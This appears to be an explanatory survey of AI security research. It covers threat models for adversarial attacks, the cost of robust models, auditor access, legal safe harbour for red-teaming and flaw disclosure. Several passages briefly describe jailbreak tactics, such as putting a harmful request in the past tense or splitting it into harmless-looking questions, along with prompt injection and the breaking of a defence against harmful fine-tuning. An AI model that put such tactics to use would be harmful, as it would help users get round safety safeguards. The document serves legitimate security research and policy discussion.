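There is less evidence of real attacks on AI, and most of it involves simple methods. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. The phishing pages from 2022 relied on blurred logos and altered names. The prompt injections in *BrowseSafe++* came from live web pages, so people are planting them. But finding an injection doesn't show that an agent followed it. The people who planted these injections most resemble the attackers with no access to the model in Shahriar and colleagues' count.

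### What incident records miss

When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" found two, and "adversarial machine learning" found six. These low counts do not prove that attacks were rare, because attacks can go unnoticed. A fraud detector raises no alarm when an altered input fools it, and a model keeps working after someone copies it through its API. A victim who does notice may not know the cause or may prefer not to publish it. Crude, visible or embarrassing attacks are therefore more likely to be recorded.

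The missing attacks matter because companies need some estimate of how often attacks happen to decide which defences are worth paying for. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist altered inputs. The resistant model makes more mistakes on normal inputs. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and r is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake, then their equation implies that the resistant model breaks even when it loses this much accuracy:

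$$z=\frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

The equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the resistant model performs as well under attack as on normal inputs. It also leaves out the computing needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can be over 1,000 times greater for a resistant model.

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and a company believes that one input in 1,000 is an attack. The table shows how the largest acceptable loss of accuracy changes if the company has missed nine attacks out of ten, or if each attack also costs more than an ordinary mistake:

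| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The same | About 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% | The same | About 1 percentage point |
| 1% | Ten times as much | About 8.7 percentage points |

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a model that resists attacks, except where attacks are frequent or very costly. One example is loan fraud, where the thief may move the money beyond a court's reach. A company that doesn't know how many attacks it has missed can rarely rule out being an exception.

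A company's own losses also don't measure all the harm. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a firm that sells a malware detector which fails to stop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The customer pays the ransom, while the firm's contract usually protects it from the loss. The same problem arises when someone uses a language model to attack a third party. Practitioners may be right that a defence isn't worth the money to them, even if it would be worth it to the people an attack would harm.

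Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future attacks because AI is making skilled work cheaper. Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which an agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known software flaws for about $8.80 each, roughly a third of the estimated cost of a human expert. The study tested attacks on ordinary software, but Berlin argued in 2022 that attacks on detectors were expensive because of the work needed to build the tools. If agents can build those tools too, attackers who once had no reason to go beyond blurred logos may start using methods that now appear mainly in papers.

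## Proposals for choosing threat models and giving researchers access

If nobody can reliably count attacks on AI, researchers need another way to decide which attackers to study. They could copy the conditions of real products, assume the strongest plausible attacker, pick problems narrow enough to measure well, or start with the attacks that cost least. They also need suitable models to test, and several groups have proposed ways for companies to provide them.

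### Matching the rules to a real system

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued for realistic threat models when most of the field worked on image classifiers. They found well over fifty defence papers that assume the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Many of these papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would need to keep their changes too small to see.

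The usual example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so a car has to stay safe when it detects no sign.

Gilmer and colleagues suggested starting with what a real attacker's input has to achieve:

| What the input must do | Example |
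|---|---|
| Keep the content of a particular original | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Carry a message or function | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Avoid looking or sounding suspicious | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Nothing beyond fooling the model | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing a leading defence for a handwritten-digit classifier. Nobody had broken the defence under the usual rules, but it failed every time they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Another attack drew a random line across the image and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

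The case for realism is at least as strong for language models because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, the harm depends on the product around the model. However, experiments on real products are hard to reproduce. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, note that companies often update closed models without saying so, sometimes in response to newly published attacks. Two teams that test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

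If researchers could study only existing products, they would also fall behind attackers. Greshake and colleagues used mock applications to study indirect prompt injection before they could test most of the products it threatened. Gilmer and colleagues allow for such work. They ask for at least one convincing example of a real system and prefer current threats to hypothetical ones.

### Assuming the strongest plausible attacker

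A defence designed for today's attackers may fail as soon as they change their methods. Carlini illustrates this in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* with an attacker who shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. If the defender blocks one shift, the attacker switches to another. After trying all 26, the attacker can use any of about 4 × 10²⁶ other rearrangements of the alphabet.

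Schwinn and colleagues add that white-box tests have given the most accurate measure of a defence, and that academics mostly want lasting insights rather than immediate protection for a product. Assuming white-box access also helps catch bad tests. If a defence seems to hold up better against an attacker with more access, the test of that attacker was incomplete. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion".

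How strong an attacker a defender should plan for depends partly on whether the defender can respond to new attacks. The operator of a spam filter can collect new spam and retrain the filter, which Gilmer and colleagues consider a significant advantage. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to prepare for every later attack in advance. Planning for the strongest attacker is therefore more important for open-weight models than for a hosted service whose operator can watch for attacks and respond, unless a single successful attack would do serious harm.

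A very strong attacker can make a defence almost impossible to test. Rando and colleagues give the example of models meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, such as those trained with TAR. Because the attacker can change the model as well as its input, a tester has to search the model's parameters, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. The tester also has to choose many training settings, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. Qi and colleagues found this problem in TAR, which they broke by starting with smaller updates. Limiting the attacker to a set number of training steps, as TAR's designers did, makes testing easier, but no test of the model can show whether real attackers would stop there.

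### Choosing problems that researchers can measure

In older work on images, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and researchers counted the resulting mistakes. Rando and colleagues argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate:

- **Define:** People disagree about what counts as harmful, and about which attacks matter. A model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed nothing new.
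- **Solve:** Text changes one token at a time, so gradients are a poorer guide than they are for images. Without a precise goal or a limit on the attacker, nobody can prove that a defence works.
- **Evaluate:** Researchers have to judge free-form answers and check that a defence has left the model useful for an open-ended range of tasks.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend breaking these problems into simpler ones. Researchers could test whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harmful advice. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular trigger. They would then know that a successful attack exists and could compare how well different methods find it. Companies could provide such models with realistic protections built in, since outsiders don't know how commercial safeguards work.

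Schwinn and colleagues also give a good argument that their own proposal could widen the gap between research and reality. Image classifiers that resisted tiny changes sometimes failed when someone altered the colours. Putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models at the time. People found this weakness by experimenting with real models, after automated attacks had missed it.

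The history of the small-change problem supports this objection. Its inventors meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would work more widely. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions mainly optimised for the test itself and did not seem to work against other attackers. Ian Goodfellow, who helped set the toy problem and co-wrote the 2018 critique, was less dismissive than his co-authors. He thought work on small changes could still reveal how neural networks fail, which might help security later.

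Rando and colleagues answer four objections to their pessimism:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Progress looks slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones | If researchers can't solve precise problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones |
| Jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model should never give certain answers in any context | An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions |
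| Several layers of protection, with some secrecy, may be enough | They help users, but they also stop outsiders from testing the system rigorously |
| Newer models are harder to attack | They may do better on average, but most still fail under some attacks |

Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks, where changing the judge can turn a high success rate into a low one. It is weaker for prompt injection, where AgentDojo measures success precisely and at least one permission-based defence has withstood adaptive attacks. A problem can therefore be precise and still resemble real use, although AgentDojo's accounts are simulated.

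Rando and colleagues advise authors to state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to improve scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly. A paper about a real vulnerability can be valuable without a precise measure of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A paper meant to improve understanding should define its problem precisely enough for others to build on the result. A paper that tests a new search method only on Vicuna could meet this standard, but it would provide little evidence about the danger to users of GPT-6.

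### Counting the attacker's costs

The stop-sign example also illustrates why cost matters, since few people would compute a subtle alteration when they could push the sign over. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 27% of the papers they reviewed never mentioned cost, and they want every threat model to estimate it for both attacker and defender. A researcher would judge how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the effort required, then ask whether the expected damage justifies paying for a defence.

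Such estimates can change which model a company should use. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of an ordinary image classifier with two versions trained to resist attacks. One of these was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

The effort an attack takes is a less reliable guide to what researchers should study. One person may spend days finding a jailbreak that thousands of others can easily copy, so the first attacker's effort can greatly overstate what the rest need. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers can legitimately assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, while companies with limited budgets deal with common threats first.

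### Deeper access for auditors

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can find failures but can't show that none remain. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the auditor's test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They recommend giving auditors white-box access, along with documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

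For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Comparing answers could reveal cases where it does. But if the auditor also found that nobody could tell a conservative user from a liberal one by examining the model's internal activity, that would be much better evidence that the model does not tailor its answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that companies should allow at least black-box audits, because these show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of a leak. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, but an auditor still needs deeper access to rule out a rare and serious failure.

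Companies worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own tests through a special API that never releases the weights. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

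By 2026 some outside testing before release was routine, but its depth varied. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and says that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the code does not define "appropriate", they propose three levels:

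| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Gray-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A much larger jump, or a release that depends on the audit's result |

Even black-box access for an auditor can go well beyond what customers get. Charnock and colleagues include in it full reasoning text, versions of the model without refusal training and the option to switch off filters. With these, an auditor could tell whether the model or a filter had stopped an attack, which outsiders could not do with Bing Chat or GPT-4.

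Companies still largely decide who gets this access and how much, and the US government's testing framework is voluntary. A company may also change a model during a long audit and release a version the auditors did not test. An audit by a few chosen evaluators under confidentiality agreements does not let other researchers repeat the work or publish their own attacks.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

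Researchers can test many released models without special access, but doing so may break the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that leading companies' terms prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work.

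Fear of suspension may have influenced which models and attacks researchers chose. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this work used Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's. Llama was popular partly because researchers can attack a downloaded copy without risking an account suspension. Some researchers also had an incentive to study milder attacks that were less likely to provoke a company. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had done such research, so it doesn't show how many others gave up.

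Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, for instance under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, or at least provide a fair appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

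The promises would mean little if a company could decide alone who had acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed. Under the proposal, researchers could defend their conduct in court. Companies could not protect researchers from criminal charges, because that protection would require government action.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found that few companies actively protected outside researchers. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that organisations can adopt. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this safe harbour also covers people who study safety and unexpected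 behaviour.

Adoption is voluntary, so each company decides whether to offer protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies could offer it through binding promises on their websites, without waiting for a law. New laws may not provide this protection soon. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. Such research differs from attacking an AI model, though the same person may do both.

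Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) write that people often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several. They propose a standard report and a central body to pass it on to the affected developers. This would be particularly useful for jailbreaks that transfer between models. Evaluators have also begun to set their own disclosure rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including the most serious jailbreaks, but treats most behavioural flaws as a separate category.

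Legal protection makes existing access safer to use but does not expand it. It would not restore logprobs, reveal hidden filters or get a university into a programme for approved users. An automatic safeguard could still block a researcher's request even if the company had promised never to sue.

### Keeping old versions available

Silent updates to a model make it hard to repeat experiments, and retiring the model can make it impossible. Schwinn and colleagues propose research APIs that would keep fixed versions of closed models available for guaranteed periods. Charnock and colleagues likewise want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, so that others can check the evaluators' results and companies can't publish only their best results.

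Commercial services do not meet this need. A dated name such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 helps researchers identify a version but doesn't guarantee that the company will keep selling it. Only the company can preserve a closed model, and OpenAI is about to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

For an archive to be useful, a company that stores a model's weights would also need to store its filters and hidden instructions, or let researchers switch them off. Otherwise, a jailbreak might fail on the archived GPT-4o only because the company had changed the filters around it. The company might also have to restrict the archive to researchers, because an old version would keep weaknesses that the company had since fixed. To test whether an attack on GPT-4o also works on GPT-6, researchers would need access to both.

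### Company programmes for researchers

Some companies run programmes that give researchers free credits or deeper access to released models. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programmes in 2024 but found that applicants often never learned that they had been rejected. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. A company that chooses its own critics may favour people who share its views, even if it doesn't intend to. The approved-user programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI opened in 2026 offer little to researchers who study the companies' own models, because they mainly serve people who defend other software.

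Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource choose which researchers get access. Each organisation would approve its own researchers, receive access keys that the company could trace, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving outside researchers access to Meta's social media data.

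This would let a company share access without reviewing every applicant, and would make it harder to exclude an individual critic. But the company would still choose which organisations to trust, and could leave out the more critical ones. For a model with dangerous hacking abilities, the company would also have to rely on each university to keep its keys secure.
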